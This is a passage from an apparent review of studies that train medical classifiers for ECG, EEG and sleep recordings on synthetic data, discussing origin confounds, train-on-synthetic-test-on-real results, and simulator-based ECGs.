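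The two BicycleGAN rows give the most telling comparison. Once synthetic void scans replaced the real ones, origin no longer predicted the class, and accuracy on authentic scans rose from 12% to 99%, even though the replacement should have made the training data worse. The synthetic authentic images came from the same generator in both cases, so their faults alone cannot explain the 12%.

To see what the classifiers might have detected, Wimmer and colleagues computed a "fingerprint" for each generator:

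$$\text{fingerprint}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log|F(S_i)|-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log|F(R_i)|$$

Here $F$ is the Fourier transform, which splits an image into spatial frequencies. $S_i$ and $R_i$ are synthetic and real images of the same class, with 5,000 of each. If the average spectra matched, the fingerprint would be zero everywhere. BicycleGAN's fingerprint had a clear grid pattern, which the team attributes to transposed convolution. Palette's had fainter repeating patterns.

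They then tried to remove the fingerprints. In the mixed condition, subtracting the average spectral difference from the BicycleGAN images raised accuracy on authentic scans only from 12% to 20%, and removing spectral peaks lowered it to 3%. However, the fingerprints barely changed, and removing the peaks also altered colour and brightness. The experiment shows that the classifiers used the images' origin, but not that they recognised it by the fingerprints.

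Later work has tested other cues in the same way. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, added both localised and diffuse shortcuts to medical images. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) tied a confounder to the label in 95% of training images, then tested with the link removed and with it reversed. Nobody appears to have repeated the $\alpha$ experiment with ECGs, EEGs or heart sounds. The case for this shortcut in ECGs and heart sounds relies on analogy with images, but there is one closely related study of EEGs.

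### Synthetic seizures with real background

*Synthesizing Epileptic Seizures* (Moutonnet, Corneck and colleagues, 2026) introduces GP-EEG, a generator that builds a seizure from short stretches of signal, each with its own rhythm and roughness, then passes the result through a neural network that makes it look more like EEG. The paper compares GP-EEG with three existing generators: COSCI-GAN, TimeVAE and the diffusion model ImagenTime.

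The real data came from 14 adults in the Siena collection and from children in the CHB-MIT collection in Boston. The team cut the recordings into four-second windows and trained a small network, EEGNet, to tell seizures from background. The training data combined synthetic seizures with real background, which corresponds to $\alpha=1$. The team trained each detector on all patients but one and tested it on real seizures and background from the remaining patient. They also trained a baseline detector on real seizures and the same background windows.

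| Source of training seizures | Siena recall | Siena AUROC | CHB-MIT recall | CHB-MIT AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 71% | 0.86 | 65% | 0.79 |
| COSCI-GAN | 0.3% | 0.51 | 0% | 0.49 |
| TimeVAE | 0% | 0.55 | 0.1% | 0.53 |
| ImagenTime | 1.7% | 0.55 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| GP-EEG | 63% | 0.85 | 51% | 0.74 |

The detectors trained with the three existing generators classified almost every real window as background, the class whose training examples were real. Their AUROCs were close to 0.5, so changing the threshold would not have helped. Moutonnet and colleagues had warned that the network "may exploit domain shift during training", and conclude that these detectors learned to separate real from synthetic windows.

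That explanation is plausible, but the study design does not prove it. Another possible explanation is that the existing generators made seizures too unlike real ones for a detector to learn anything useful from them. Testing the detectors on synthetic background would help distinguish the two explanations, because a detector that relied on origin would classify it as seizure.

The result for GP-EEG is more encouraging. All the test windows were real, so a detector that used only origin could not have ranked seizures above background, as this one did (AUROC 0.85). It was also tested on a new patient, so it could not have succeeded by recognising individuals. The detector may still have relied partly on origin, because a cue missing from every real window can lower recall without changing the ranking, as in the earlier worked example. This fits the Siena results, where recall fell from 71%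 to 63%, precision rose from 77% to 84%, and AUROC barely changed. On CHB-MIT, precision and AUROC fell as well as recall, so a shifted threshold cannot fully explain that result.

A second experiment in the same paper provides further evidence. The team kept the real seizures and added an equal number of synthetic ones, so half the seizures were synthetic but all the background was still real. They weighted the two classes equally in training, so among real windows, background carried twice the total weight of seizures. A detector that recognises origin should learn to halve the odds of a seizure for any real window, giving a window with evenly balanced evidence a probability of 33% instead of 50%. Recall should fall and precision should rise, with little change in AUROC.

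The three existing generators produced this pattern on both data sets. In all six cases, recall fell by 5 to 22 percentage points and precision rose. AUROC changed by less than 0.01 in five cases and rose by 0.03 in the other. With GP-EEG, recall rose slightly on both data sets, which suggests that its synthetic seizures were harder to tell from real ones or more useful for training.

### Ordinary designs that create the same confound

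Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Bias in Generative Data Augmentation for Medical AI*, describe an ordinary study of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in which image origin was confounded with diagnosis. The study added 3,000 synthetic images, all of diseased eyes, to 7,000 real images of diseased eyes and 20,000 of healthy ones. In that training set, any sign that an image is synthetic guarantees that it is labeled diseased.

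Their brain-tumour task shows that synthetic images can do harm without this confound. Origin did not predict the diagnosis, because 60% of the images in each class were synthetic, yet adding the synthetic images lowered the accuracy of every classifier tested. Liu and colleagues attribute such losses to a mismatch in high spatial frequencies. Their correction replaces the high-frequency statistics of each synthetic image with those of similar real images, then restores the detail with a network trained only on real images. Classifiers trained with the corrected images beat those trained without synthetic images on all three tasks. The team recommend processing the real training and test images in the same way, so part of the gain may come from the processing itself.

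Adding equal numbers of synthetic images to every class can also create the confound if the real classes are unequal. *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* used a skin-lesion collection with 6,306 real training images in seven classes, only 72 of them in the rarest. With one synthetic image for every real one, each class receives about 900 synthetic images. The rarest class is then 93% synthetic, compared with 50% for the whole training set. With two of the four generators, most classifier designs usually lost accuracy on this collection, but the paper did not test whether they used an image's origin to predict its class.

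Even when origin alone doesn't predict the diagnosis, it can do so in combination with another variable, such as the recording machine. Suppose a hospital recorded most of its ill patients on machine A and most of its healthy ones on machine B, and a developer adds synthetic recordings to make up for the shortage of healthy patients on A and ill patients on B.

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
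| Real, ill | 950 | 50 |
| Real, healthy | 50 | 950 |
| Synthetic, ill | 0 | 900 |
| Synthetic, healthy | 900 | 0 |

Each machine now has 950 ill and 950 healthy cases. Half of the real recordings and half of the synthetic ones are ill cases. Neither machine nor origin predicts the diagnosis on its own, but together they identify it in 3,700 of the 3,800 recordings. For example, a synthetic recording in the style of machine B is always an ill case. A rule based on this combination would be no better than guessing for new patients whose machine is unrelated to their diagnosis.

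*From Fake to Real* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2023) proves that adding synthetic data can never remove this problem completely, because the added examples do not change the link between machine and diagnosis among the real examples. The theorem shows that the cue exists, but not that a network will use it or that the synthetic data do more harm than good.

*To do(x) or not to do(x)*, a 2026 study on detecting fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, reports contrary evidence. The training data linked the disease to the patient's sex. For every real image, the researchers generated a synthetic one, reversing the link between sex and disease across the synthetic set. Sex and origin together therefore predicted the disease, much as in the table above. Adding the synthetic images still improved the classifier at every strength of the original link. Weakening the link with sex may have helped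 the classifier more than the new cue harmed it.

### Balancing origin within each class

To keep origin from predicting the diagnosis, Raja Babu and colleagues recommend giving every class the same proportion of synthetic examples. If another variable, such as the recording machine, is also linked to the diagnosis, the proportion has to be the same for every combination of machine and diagnosis, and the link must also be absent from the real recordings.

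Balancing the ratio of synthetic to real recordings across diagnoses can require many synthetic healthy ones when a disease is rare. A developer who adds 927 synthetic ECGs of atrial flutter to the 73 in PTB-XL has 12.7 synthetic flutter recordings for every real one. Matching that ratio for 10,000 real healthy ECGs would take about 127,000 synthetic ones. The alternative is to discard most of the real healthy recordings.

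Qraitem and colleagues avoid mixing real and synthetic images by pre-training on balanced synthetic images and then fine-tuning on real ones. They tested this on photographs of dogs and birds in which the background was linked to the animal, and measured accuracy on the worst-performing combination of animal and background. Training on real images alone gave 31%. Adding synthetic images to balance the groups gave 60%, so a confounded mixture was still much better than no synthetic data. Training in two stages gave 73%, but reversing the order gave only 60%. Finishing on real images evidently matters, so the advantage over mixing may not come only from removing the origin cue.

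Neither approach guarantees that synthetic data will help. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* describes a balanced design that added synthetic images to 500 real ones per class to reach 2,000, and reports that the value of augmentation depended on the generator and the task. For EEG, *Generative Augmentation for EEG Motor Imagery Classification* (2026) used a generator that produced every class of imagined movement. Synthetic trials alone trained some classifiers well above chance, in some cases almost as well as real trials did. Adding them to real trials brought little benefit and could even make EEGNet worse. The synthetic trials resembled a typical example of each class more than individual recordings.

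Balancing also cannot remove artefacts that differ between the synthetic classes. If half of each class is synthetic, a network can use such an artefact to classify the synthetic half and the clinical feature to classify the real half. It may then learn little more about the disease than it would from the real half alone. If all the training data are synthetic, origin cannot predict the diagnosis, but the network can still use the artefact instead of the clinical feature.

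Wimmer and colleagues found that images of authentic and void security labels had different fingerprints, even when the same type of generator had made both. A classifier trained only on BicycleGAN images was 69% accurate on real void scans, compared with 84% for one trained on real data. The different fingerprints could explain the lower accuracy. But BicycleGAN also never produced a void image with the void pattern covering only a small part of the sticker, as it does in some real scans, so the classifier may just have missed those harder cases.

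## Learned generators: classifiers trained on synthetic recordings and tested on patients

A classifier trained only on synthetic recordings cannot learn to diagnose by telling real recordings from synthetic ones, but it may still do far worse on patients than one trained on real recordings. Hyland and colleagues' "train on synthetic, test on real" (TSTR) design measures this gap. Researchers have applied it mostly to ECGs, and occasionally to sleep and brain recordings.

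### Running a TSTR experiment

A careful developer first divides the patients into training, validation and test groups, keeping all of each patient's recordings in the same group. The developer trains the generator on the training group's recordings, and trains two classifiers of the same design, one on the generator's synthetic recordings and the other, as a reference, on the training group's real ones. The synthetic recordings usually have the same mix of diagnoses as the training group. The developer then tests both classifiers on the test group.

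Researchers who work on image generators often call the TSTR score "GAN-train" and the TRTS score "GAN-test".

The recordings have to be split by patient because two recordings from one person resemble each other. If a test patient also has recordings in the training data, the reference classifier can succeed by recognising the person, which makes the synthetic-to-real gap look wider than it is. If the generator was trained on the test patient's recordings, it may reproduce them. The synthetic-trained classifier then learns from near-copies of the test set, which makes the gap look narrower, but not necessarily by enough to offset the first error.

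Martin, Sauleau and colleagues (2025), in *MerGen*, took this precaution with recordings from the fine electrodes that surgeons lower into the brain when implanting a stimulator for Parkinson's disease. They had 8,630 three-second signals from 63 patients, and put 51 patients in the training set and 12 in the test set. They note that signals from the same patient are likely to be correlated, especially in their artefacts. Alzantot, Garcia and Srivastava (2021), in *PhysioGAN*, used 418 ten-second ECG segments from a collection covering only 45 people. They split the segments 75/25 into training and test sets, but don't say whether each person's segments all went into the same set.

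Developers train a network over many passes through the training data and keep the version that scores best on validation recordings. If the validation recordings are real, patient data have helped to choose the classifier, and the result is no longer what a developer with only synthetic data would get.

### Three generators tested on the same patients

Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff (2023), in *Diffusion-based Conditional ECG Generation with Structured State Space Models*, trained and tested classifiers on all four combinations of real and synthetic data, using three generators. Their own generator, SSSD-ECG, is a diffusion model with layers designed to relate distant points in a signal. The other two are GANs: WaveGAN*, an ECG version of Donahue and colleagues' audio generator, and Pulse2Pulse, a related design that starts from noise as long as the signal.

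The researchers used an earlier release of PTB-XL, with 21,837 ECGs from 18,885 patients. Each ECG is labelled with one or more of 71 statements, such as "normal" or "atrial fibrillation". The dataset comes divided into ten parts, with all of a patient's recordings in the same part. The researchers trained the generators on eight parts, used one for validation, and kept the last, with 2,203 ECGs, as the test set. For every real ECG, they generated a synthetic one with the same statements, so the synthetic dataset matched the real one in size and in how often each statement occurred.

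The classifier had to predict all 71 statements. Its score is the unweighted average of the AUROCs for each statement, so a statement with a few dozen examples counts as much as a common one.

| Generator | Train synthetic, test synthetic | Train real, test synthetic | Train synthetic, test real | Gap from the real-data reference (0.93) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaveGAN* | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
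| Pulse2Pulse | 0.995 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| SSSD-ECG | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.09 |

The three classifiers trained on synthetic recordings scored within 0.02 of each other on synthetic tests but up to 0.26 apart on patients. A developer with no patient recordings would have chosen Pulse2Pulse, whose classifier was only slightly better than guessing on real ECGs. Validation would not have helped, because the developer would have had only synthetic recordings to validate on, and the researchers had already chosen each classifier by its score on such recordings.

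The synthetic scores are also higher than the 0.93 for a classifier trained and tested on real ECGs. Real diagnoses overlap and cardiologists disagree about them, which limits how well any classifier can do. A score of 0.995 on 71 findings means the synthetic classes are easier to separate than the real ones. It looks like success unless a developer knows the usual score on patients, which might make them suspicious.

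A classifier trained on real ECGs scored only 0.65 on WaveGAN* output, but one trained on WaveGAN* output scored 0.98 on more of the same. The synthetic ECGs therefore contain plenty of information about their labels, but in a form that a classifier trained on patients mostly cannot use. Either artefacts that vary with the label or badly distorted clinical features would produce this pattern. In the averaged heartbeats that Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff compared, WaveGAN* produced heavy interference and often no visible P or T wave, while Pulse2Pulse inverted the T wave in one lead of healthy ECGs.

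The design of the GANs could have introduced label-dependent artefacts. The researchers controlled which ECG the generator made by letting the labels set the scale and offset of the signals passing through its layers. Each combination of labels could therefore leave its own slight pattern in the output, whether or not the heartbeat looked right. The researchers did not test for this, and suggest instead that GANs tend to reproduce only part of the variety in real data.

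The SSSD-ECG result needs a different explanation. The classifier trained on real ECGs scored 0.94 on the synthetic ones, slightly above its score on patients, and a cardiologist found the synthetic ECGs hard to tell from real ones, so they must contain fairly clear clinical features. Yet a classifier trained on them lost 0.09 on patients. It may have relied partly on something other than those features, or the synthetic ECGs may have been too typical to prepare it for unusual patients. Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff point to the difficulty of the task, since some statements occur fewer than 100 times in the collection and many combinations are rarer.

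For all three generators, the gap cannot be explained by a change in class balance or a misplaced threshold. The synthetic classes had the same frequencies as the real ones, and AUROC does not depend on a threshold.

### When a lower synthetic score is better

A later study shows even more clearly how misleading the synthetic score can be. In *Synthetic ECG Generation for Data Augmentation and Transfer Learning in Arrhythmia Classification*, Núñez, Arjona and Béjar (2024) trained classifiers to recognise seven heart rhythms in PTB-XL, in a large Chinese-American collection called Chapman, and in the two combined. They compared SSSD-ECG with another diffusion model, which they call Time-Diffusion, and with Time-VQVAE. Time-VQVAE splits a signal into low and high frequencies and encodes each part as a sequence of entries from a learned dictionary of patterns. To make a new ECG, it generates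 sequences of entries and decodes them into a signal.

The table gives AUROC, averaged over 25 repetitions of each experiment. "Synthetic" and "real" refer to the test recordings.

| Training data | PTB-XL: synthetic | PTB-XL: real | Chapman: synthetic | Chapman: real | Combined: synthetic | Combined: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSSD-ECG | 0.993 | 0.717 | 0.980 | 0.788 | 0.993 | 0.829 |
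| Time-Diffusion | 0.996 | 0.861 | 0.978 | 0.896 | 0.994 | 0.842 |
| Time-VQVAE | 0.936 | 0.891 | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.876 | 0.876 |
| All three generators pooled | 0.979 | 0.895 | 0.963 | 0.931 | 0.970 | 0.913 |
| Real ECGs | – | 0.953 | – | 0.962 | – | 0.968 |

On all three data sets, the classifier that scored lowest on synthetic ECGs scored highest on real ones. For Time-VQVAE, the classifier's two scores were almost identical on Chapman and on the combined data. For that classifier, the synthetic classes were apparently about as hard to separate as the real ones, whereas the diffusion models produced classes that were too easy to separate. Three generators are too few to establish a rule, and a low synthetic score can also mean that a generator mislabels its recordings. But in these results, a higher synthetic score did not indicate better performance on real ECGs.

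On every data set, classifiers trained on the pooled output of all three generators had a higher AUROC on real ECGs than those trained on the output of any single generator. Núñez and colleagues describe the pooled results as a compromise between the individual ones, which is true of some of their other measures but not of AUROC. Pooling may have helped because an artefact from one generator is a less reliable cue when two-thirds of the recordings lack it. The pooled recordings may also have covered more of the variety in patients, or been more numerous, and the study does not separate these possibilities.

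SSSD-ECG did much worse here than in the study that introduced it. Its gap on PTB-XL was 0.24, compared with 0.09, although classifying seven rhythms should be easier than classifying 71 statements. The classifier, labels and generator training all differed between the two studies. A TSTR score therefore describes one set-up, and a developer cannot assume that a generator will do as well with another classifier or disease.

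Class balance also affected the results in this study, as the comparison between the classifiers trained on real ECGs and on Time-VQVAE output shows. On the synthetic tests, accuracy and the average recall over the seven rhythms were almost equal, which suggests that the synthetic classes were about the same size. In PTB-XL, by contrast, 82% of the ECGs used had a normal rhythm, so a classifier that labeled every ECG normal would have been 82% accurate.

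| Training data, tested on real PTB-XL ECGs | Accuracy | Average recall | Average precision | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 92% | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Time-VQVAE | 73% | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.43 |

The synthetic-trained classifier had the higher average recall. It was trained on as many examples of rare rhythms as of normal ones, so it diagnosed rare rhythms more readily and raised more false alarms. Much of its 19-point loss in accuracy may come from this tendency, although its lower AUROC suggests that it was also worse at telling the rhythms apart.

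### Fine-tuning only the last layers

Núñez and colleagues then tried to fix the synthetic-trained classifiers with real ECGs. They left unchanged the convolutional layers, which extract features from the signal. They retrained only the final layers, which turn those features into a diagnosis, on 20% to 100% of the real training data.

This did little to close the gap. With Time-VQVAE and all the real PTB-XL data, AUROC rose from 0.891 to 0.906 and average F1 stayed at 0.43. Accuracy rose from 73% to 86%, but average recall fell from 0.68 to 0.40. The final layers had evidently learned that most real ECGs are normal, but had not become much better at recognising abnormal ones. On Chapman, AUROC fell slightly.

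On all three data sets, a classifier trained from scratch on 20% of the real ECGs had a higher average F1 than any classifier pre-trained on synthetic ECGs and fine-tuned on all the real ones. It also had a higher AUROC on PTB-XL (0.955) and on the combined data. On Chapman, its AUROC was 0.933, close to the 0.935 of the classifier pre-trained on the pooled output of all three generators. However, pre-training roughly halved the time needed to train on the real data.

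The most likely explanation is that features learned from synthetic ECGs were a poor basis for diagnosing patients, however the final layers combined them. This is a stronger finding than a low TSTR score alone, because it means the fault was not just in the final decision. Pre-training on synthetic recordings may still be useful, since fine-tuning the whole network would have let the features change too.

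Shuai and colleagues found that a benefit from synthetic pre-training can disappear once a classifier is trained on enough real labels. They trained a network to match ECGs with written reports, with and without synthetic ECGs in the training data, then used it to diagnose PTB-XL patients without any training on PTB-XL labels. Adding synthetic ECGs raised AUROC from 0.68 to 0.75 for heart attacks and from 0.60 to 0.74 for changes in the ST segment or T wave, the part of the trace after the QRS complex. After fine-tuning on real PTB-XL labels, the advantage shrank to about 0.001 for heart attacks and 0.002 for ST/T changes.

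### Sleep recordings with labels added afterwards

*From Real to Synthetic* (Huttunen, Kainulainen and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller gap, using synthetic overnight sleep recordings. Doctors use real recordings of this kind to diagnose sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops or becomes shallow. The generator, PSG-GAN, produces four signals together, 32 minutes at a time: brain activity, eye movements, air pressure at the nose, and the pulse as measured by a light sensor on the skin.

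The team first trained a scoring program on 1,852 real recordings from the MESA collection. The program assigns each 30 seconds to one of five stages of sleep or wakefulness and marks breathing events second by second. They trained PSG-GAN without labels on 1,402 recordings from a different collection, STAGES. They then used PSG-GAN to generate more than 10,000 hours of signals, used the first program to label them, and trained a new scoring program of the same design from scratch on these labeled signals.

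The scores are Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the reference labels after allowing for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. On MESA, the program trained on synthetic recordings agreed with the human sleep-stage labels 74.1% of the time. Chance agreement was about 28%, so kappa is $(0.741-0.28)/(1-0.28)=0.64$.

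| Real test set | Sleep stages: trained on real | Sleep stages: trained on synthetic | Breathing events: trained on real | Breathing events: trained on synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MESA (100 people) | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Apnoea patients in Finland (50) | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Finnish volunteers (100) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

For sleep stages the gap is between 0.04 and 0.08. The synthetic-trained program's kappas of 0.63 to 0.71 are also similar to those of human experts, who reached 0.63 and 0.71 when they scored the same nights in two studies that Huttunen and colleagues cite. For breathing events, accuracy would have been a poor measure of performance. The synthetic-trained program classified 97.4% of seconds correctly in the volunteers, but chance agreement was about 94% because most seconds contain no event.

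The experiment departs from a pure TSTR design in several ways, most of which favour the synthetic data. The training labels came from a program that had learned from real recordings with human labels, so the new program was in effect trained to imitate it. The team used real validation recordings from all three test collections to help choose the new program's final version. They also chose the version of PSG-GAN whose output was most similar to real data, as judged using the first scoring program. For the volunteers, the reference labels came from an earlier automatic program, so the scores in the last row measure agreement between programs.

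The reference program, however, had an advantage on the MESA test set, where the gap is largest, because it was trained on MESA while the synthetic signals imitated STAGES. A cleaner comparison would use a reference program trained on the real STAGES recordings with the same automatic labels.

SSSD-ECG and the two GANs it was compared with receive the diagnosis as an input, so they can attach a pattern to it that has nothing to do with the disease. PSG-GAN generates recordings without being given a sleep stage, and the first scoring program labels them afterwards, so an artefact can become linked to a stage only if it tends to accompany features that the program uses. This may help to explain the small gap, but the study did not include a version of PSG-GAN that receives labels, so the effect is unknown. The new program also inherits the first one's mistakes.

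The synthetic signals still had recognisable faults. The scoring program detected about a quarter less deep sleep and rapid eye movement (REM) sleep in them than in the real STAGES recordings. During REM sleep, a median of 30% of the variation in synthetic pulse rate was at high frequencies, compared with 21% in the real recordings. The nasal pressure signal was flat or noisy in parts of the real training data, and PSG-GAN reproduced those faults. Huttunen and colleagues suggest that it also exaggerated them, and that this may be one reason for the weaker detection of breathing events.

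### Adding synthetic recordings to real ones

Developers who already have real recordings usually want to know how many synthetic ones to add, not whether to discard the real ones. Shuai and colleagues trained classifiers on PTB-XL alone and on PTB-XL plus synthetic ECGs equal to 10%, 50% or 100% of the real data. The table gives AUROC on real ECGs.

| Synthetic ECGs added | Heart attack | ST/T changes | Conduction disturbance |
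|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9086 | 0.9217 | 0.9014 |
| 10% | 0.9131 | 0.9295 | 0.9156 |
| 50% | 0.9151 | 0.9283 | 0.9214 |
| 100% | 0.9105 | 0.9192 | 0.9166 |

Adding 50% synthetic ECGs gave a higher AUROC than adding 100% for all three diagnoses, but the differences were less than 0.01. The largest gain over real data alone was 0.02. For ST/T changes, 10% was slightly better than 50%, and 100% was slightly worse than adding none. But for conduction disturbance, where electrical signals travel abnormally through the heart, AUPRC rose steadily from 0.746 without synthetic ECGs to 0.778 with 100%. The experiment supports adding a moderate amount more than it supports any particular ratio.

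Shuai and colleagues based their warning about generator artefacts, mentioned earlier, on the decline at 100%, but they did not test that explanation. The decline could also have occurred because the real recordings, which match the test patients better, made up only half of the training set at that point. The gain at lower ratios may not come from synthesis itself. Their generator learned from MIMIC-IV, a hospital collection with ECGs from about 154,000 patients, so it could have passed on information about many people who were not in the classifier's PTB-XL training data.

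In the ECG study by Núñez and colleagues, adding synthetic recordings to the real training data made almost no difference on PTB-XL or Chapman. On the combined data, it raised AUROC from 0.968 to between 0.973 and 0.974. Classifiers trained only on synthetic recordings did much worse on the same data, so including real recordings in the training set seems to have prevented most of the drop in performance.

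Martin and colleagues also found that training on real and synthetic signals together worked best. Their classifier judged from one second of signal whether the electrode had reached the subthalamic nucleus, the brain structure the surgeons were aiming for. It was significantly more accurate on the 12 test patients when trained on both kinds of signal than when trained on real ones alone. The team concludes that the synthetic signals were realistic and varied, but not enough to replace real ones.

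Their generator also shows that a classifier may be unable to detect an artefact. It makes long signals by joining three-second pieces that share a starting point, so an event can recur every three seconds, which would not happen in a real brain. A trainee who listened to a long recording might notice the repetition. The classifier received only one second at a time, so it could not use the repetition.

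### A synthetic data set made of near-copies

One study seems to find almost no gap, and it used a very different method from the others. Yoo, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *Design and technical validation to generate a synthetic 12-lead electrocardiogram dataset*, produced 6,000 synthetic ECGs, 1,000 for healthy hearts and 1,000 for each of five abnormalities. They trained five classifiers on them, each to separate one abnormality from normal, and report that these performed similarly to classifiers trained on the corresponding real ECGs. They also tested the synthetic-trained classifiers on real ECGs and found an average accuracy of 93.41%.

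Their generator does not invent a patient. It predicts each lead of an ECG from three other leads of the same real ECG. For half of the leads, simple arithmetic could do the same job. The six leads that come from electrodes on the arms and legs contain only two independent signals, so any two of them determine the other four. For example, the generator predicts lead I from the leads called aVR and aVL and one chest lead, but the first two are enough:

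$$\text{I}=\tfrac23(\text{aVL}-\text{aVR})$$

Each of the six limb leads in the synthetic ECGs was generated from inputs that included at least two other limb leads. It is therefore unsurprising that the synthetic signals were nearly identical to the real ones, with an average cosine similarity of 0.993, where 1 means the same shape.

A classifier trained on such recordings should work on patients, because the recordings are almost the patients' own ECGs. The team took the real test ECGs from the same 6,000 it had used to make the synthetic set. Unless it removed the synthetic version of every test ECG from the training data, the classifiers were trained on near-copies of the ECGs used to test them.

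The statistical comparison is also limited. Yoo and colleagues used a t-test at a strict 1% significance level to compare real-trained and synthetic-trained classifiers over five rounds of training and testing. With so few rounds, the test could easily miss a difference of a few percentage points, so a non-significant result would not show that the classifiers are equally good.

### Different faults, the same TSTR score

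Alzantot and colleagues compared several generators on telling atrial fibrillation from a normal rhythm. Besides TSTR, they measured how often a classifier trained on real ECGs gave a synthetic ECG its intended label. They also measured diversity, the average distance from each synthetic ECG to the most similar other synthetic ECG, scaled so that real data score 1.

RCGAN is the generator Hyland and colleagues introduced alongside TSTR. CRNN predicts each point of the signal from the points before it, and CVRAE learns to compress ECGs and reconstruct them. PhysioGAN combines this kind of compression with a GAN, and its training penalises output that is too repetitive.

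| Source of training ECGs | Intended label recognised | Diversity | AUROC on real ECGs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 97% | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| RCGAN | 100% | 0.06 | 0.52 |
| CRNN | 67% | 1.03 | 0.46 |
| CVRAE | 67% | 1.01 | 0.50 |
| PhysioGAN | 94% | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Classifiers trained on RCGAN, CRNN or CVRAE output were no better than guessing on real ECGs. Every RCGAN recording was recognisable as the right rhythm, but the recordings within each class were almost the same. CRNN and CVRAE recordings varied as much as those of real patients, but a third did not look like the rhythm they were meant to represent. RCGAN therefore needs more variety, while CRNN and CVRAE need more accurate labels. A developer cannot tell from the TSTR score which of these faults a generator has.

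Even with the two extra measurements, we can't tell what role artefacts played. RCGAN's output varied so little that almost any difference between its two typical waveforms would separate the classes perfectly, whether that difference was the missing P wave or a ripple left by the generator. A classifier that had learned the ripple would fail on patients, but one that had learned the P wave from a single example of its shape might fail too, and either could score 0.52.

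## Hand-built simulators: classifiers tested on patient ECGs

Hand-built simulators use explicit rules to create most of the differences between healthy and ill recordings. This makes a classifier's failure on patients easier to interpret than with a learned generator, where nobody can list all the differences. Nonaka and Seita built each simulated heartbeat from five bell-shaped curves, trained classifiers on the simulated ECGs, and tested them on patient ECGs from PTB-XL.

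### Four abnormalities and ten networks

Nonaka and Seita simulated atrial fibrillation, atrial flutter, premature ventricular beats and Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome. In Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome, an extra pathway from the atria lets part of the ventricles activate early. The QRS complex then starts sooner after the P wave, lasts longer and begins with a gradual slope called a delta wave. Their simulator imitates the syndrome by adding a delta wave to the normal beat. For flutter, it removes the P wave and adds a repeating wave similar to the one it uses for fibrillation.

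Each classifier had to separate one abnormality from normal ECGs, using a single lead. Nonaka and Seita trained it on roughly 5,000 real ECGs, on 10,000 synthetic ECGs (half of them abnormal), or on the synthetic ECGs and then the real ones. They did this with ten network designs, running each five times. For the synthetic-only classifiers, they chose the training settings using only synthetic recordings. The table gives F1 on real ECGs, averaged over the ten designs. Every test set contained the same 1,437 normal ECGs, along with ECGs showing the abnormality.

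| Abnormality | Abnormal test ECGs | Real training | Synthetic only | Synthetic, then real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flutter | 12 | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| Wolff-Parkinson-White | 15 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Premature beats | 206 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Fibrillation | 303 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.93 |

F1 depends heavily on how rare the disease is, so the very low synthetic-only scores are hard to judge on their own. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of ill patients and clears 90% of healthy people. In the flutter test, it would catch about 11 of the 12 cases and raise about 144 false alarms, for a precision of 7% and an F1 of 0.13. In the fibrillation test, the same sensitivity and specificity would give an F1 of 0.76. The next table compares the synthetic-only scores with those of this hypothetical classifier and of one that calls every ECG abnormal.

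| Abnormality | F1 at 90% sensitivity and specificity | F1 from flagging everyone | Observed F1, synthetic only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flutter | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Wolff-Parkinson-White | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Premature beats | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Fibrillation | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.49 |

The classifiers trained on real ECGs had an F1 of only 0.15 for Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome, so a classifier with a very low F1 may still be fairly good. For premature beats, the classifiers trained only on synthetic ECGs scored no better on average than flagging every patient would. They may still have learned something, because Nonaka and Seita calculated F1 at a fixed threshold of 0.5, which may have been the wrong threshold for these classifiers.

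### What AUPRC adds

AUPRC does not depend on the threshold. The table gives averages over the ten designs.

| Abnormality | Guessing | Real training | Synthetic only | Synthetic, then real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flutter | 0.008 | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.998 |
| Wolff-Parkinson-White | 0.010 | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| Premature beats | 0.13 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| Fibrillation | 0.17 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.97 |

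The synthetic-only classifiers still ranked patients much worse than classifiers trained on real ECGs did, so a misplaced threshold cannot explain the gap. Class balance cannot explain it either. When Nonaka and Seita trained on real ECGs, they gave the abnormal ones extra weight to make up for their rarity, so both groups of classifiers learned as if half of all patients were ill.

The classifiers did learn something about all four diseases, since their AUPRC was above the guessing level for each. The evidence is strongest for premature beats and fibrillation, which have hundreds of test cases. In the flutter test, a classifier that ranks one of the 12 flutter patients first and the other 11 at random scores at least 0.083, so an average of 0.11 could come from one or two easy cases. For Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome, two of the ten designs scored 0.02 or less.

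The threshold also hurt performance somewhat. For premature beats, the 50-layer network ResNet-50 had an AUPRC of 0.31 but an F1 of 0.09, less than half the F1 from flagging every patient. It must have missed most of the patients with premature beats, even though it ranked them better than chance.

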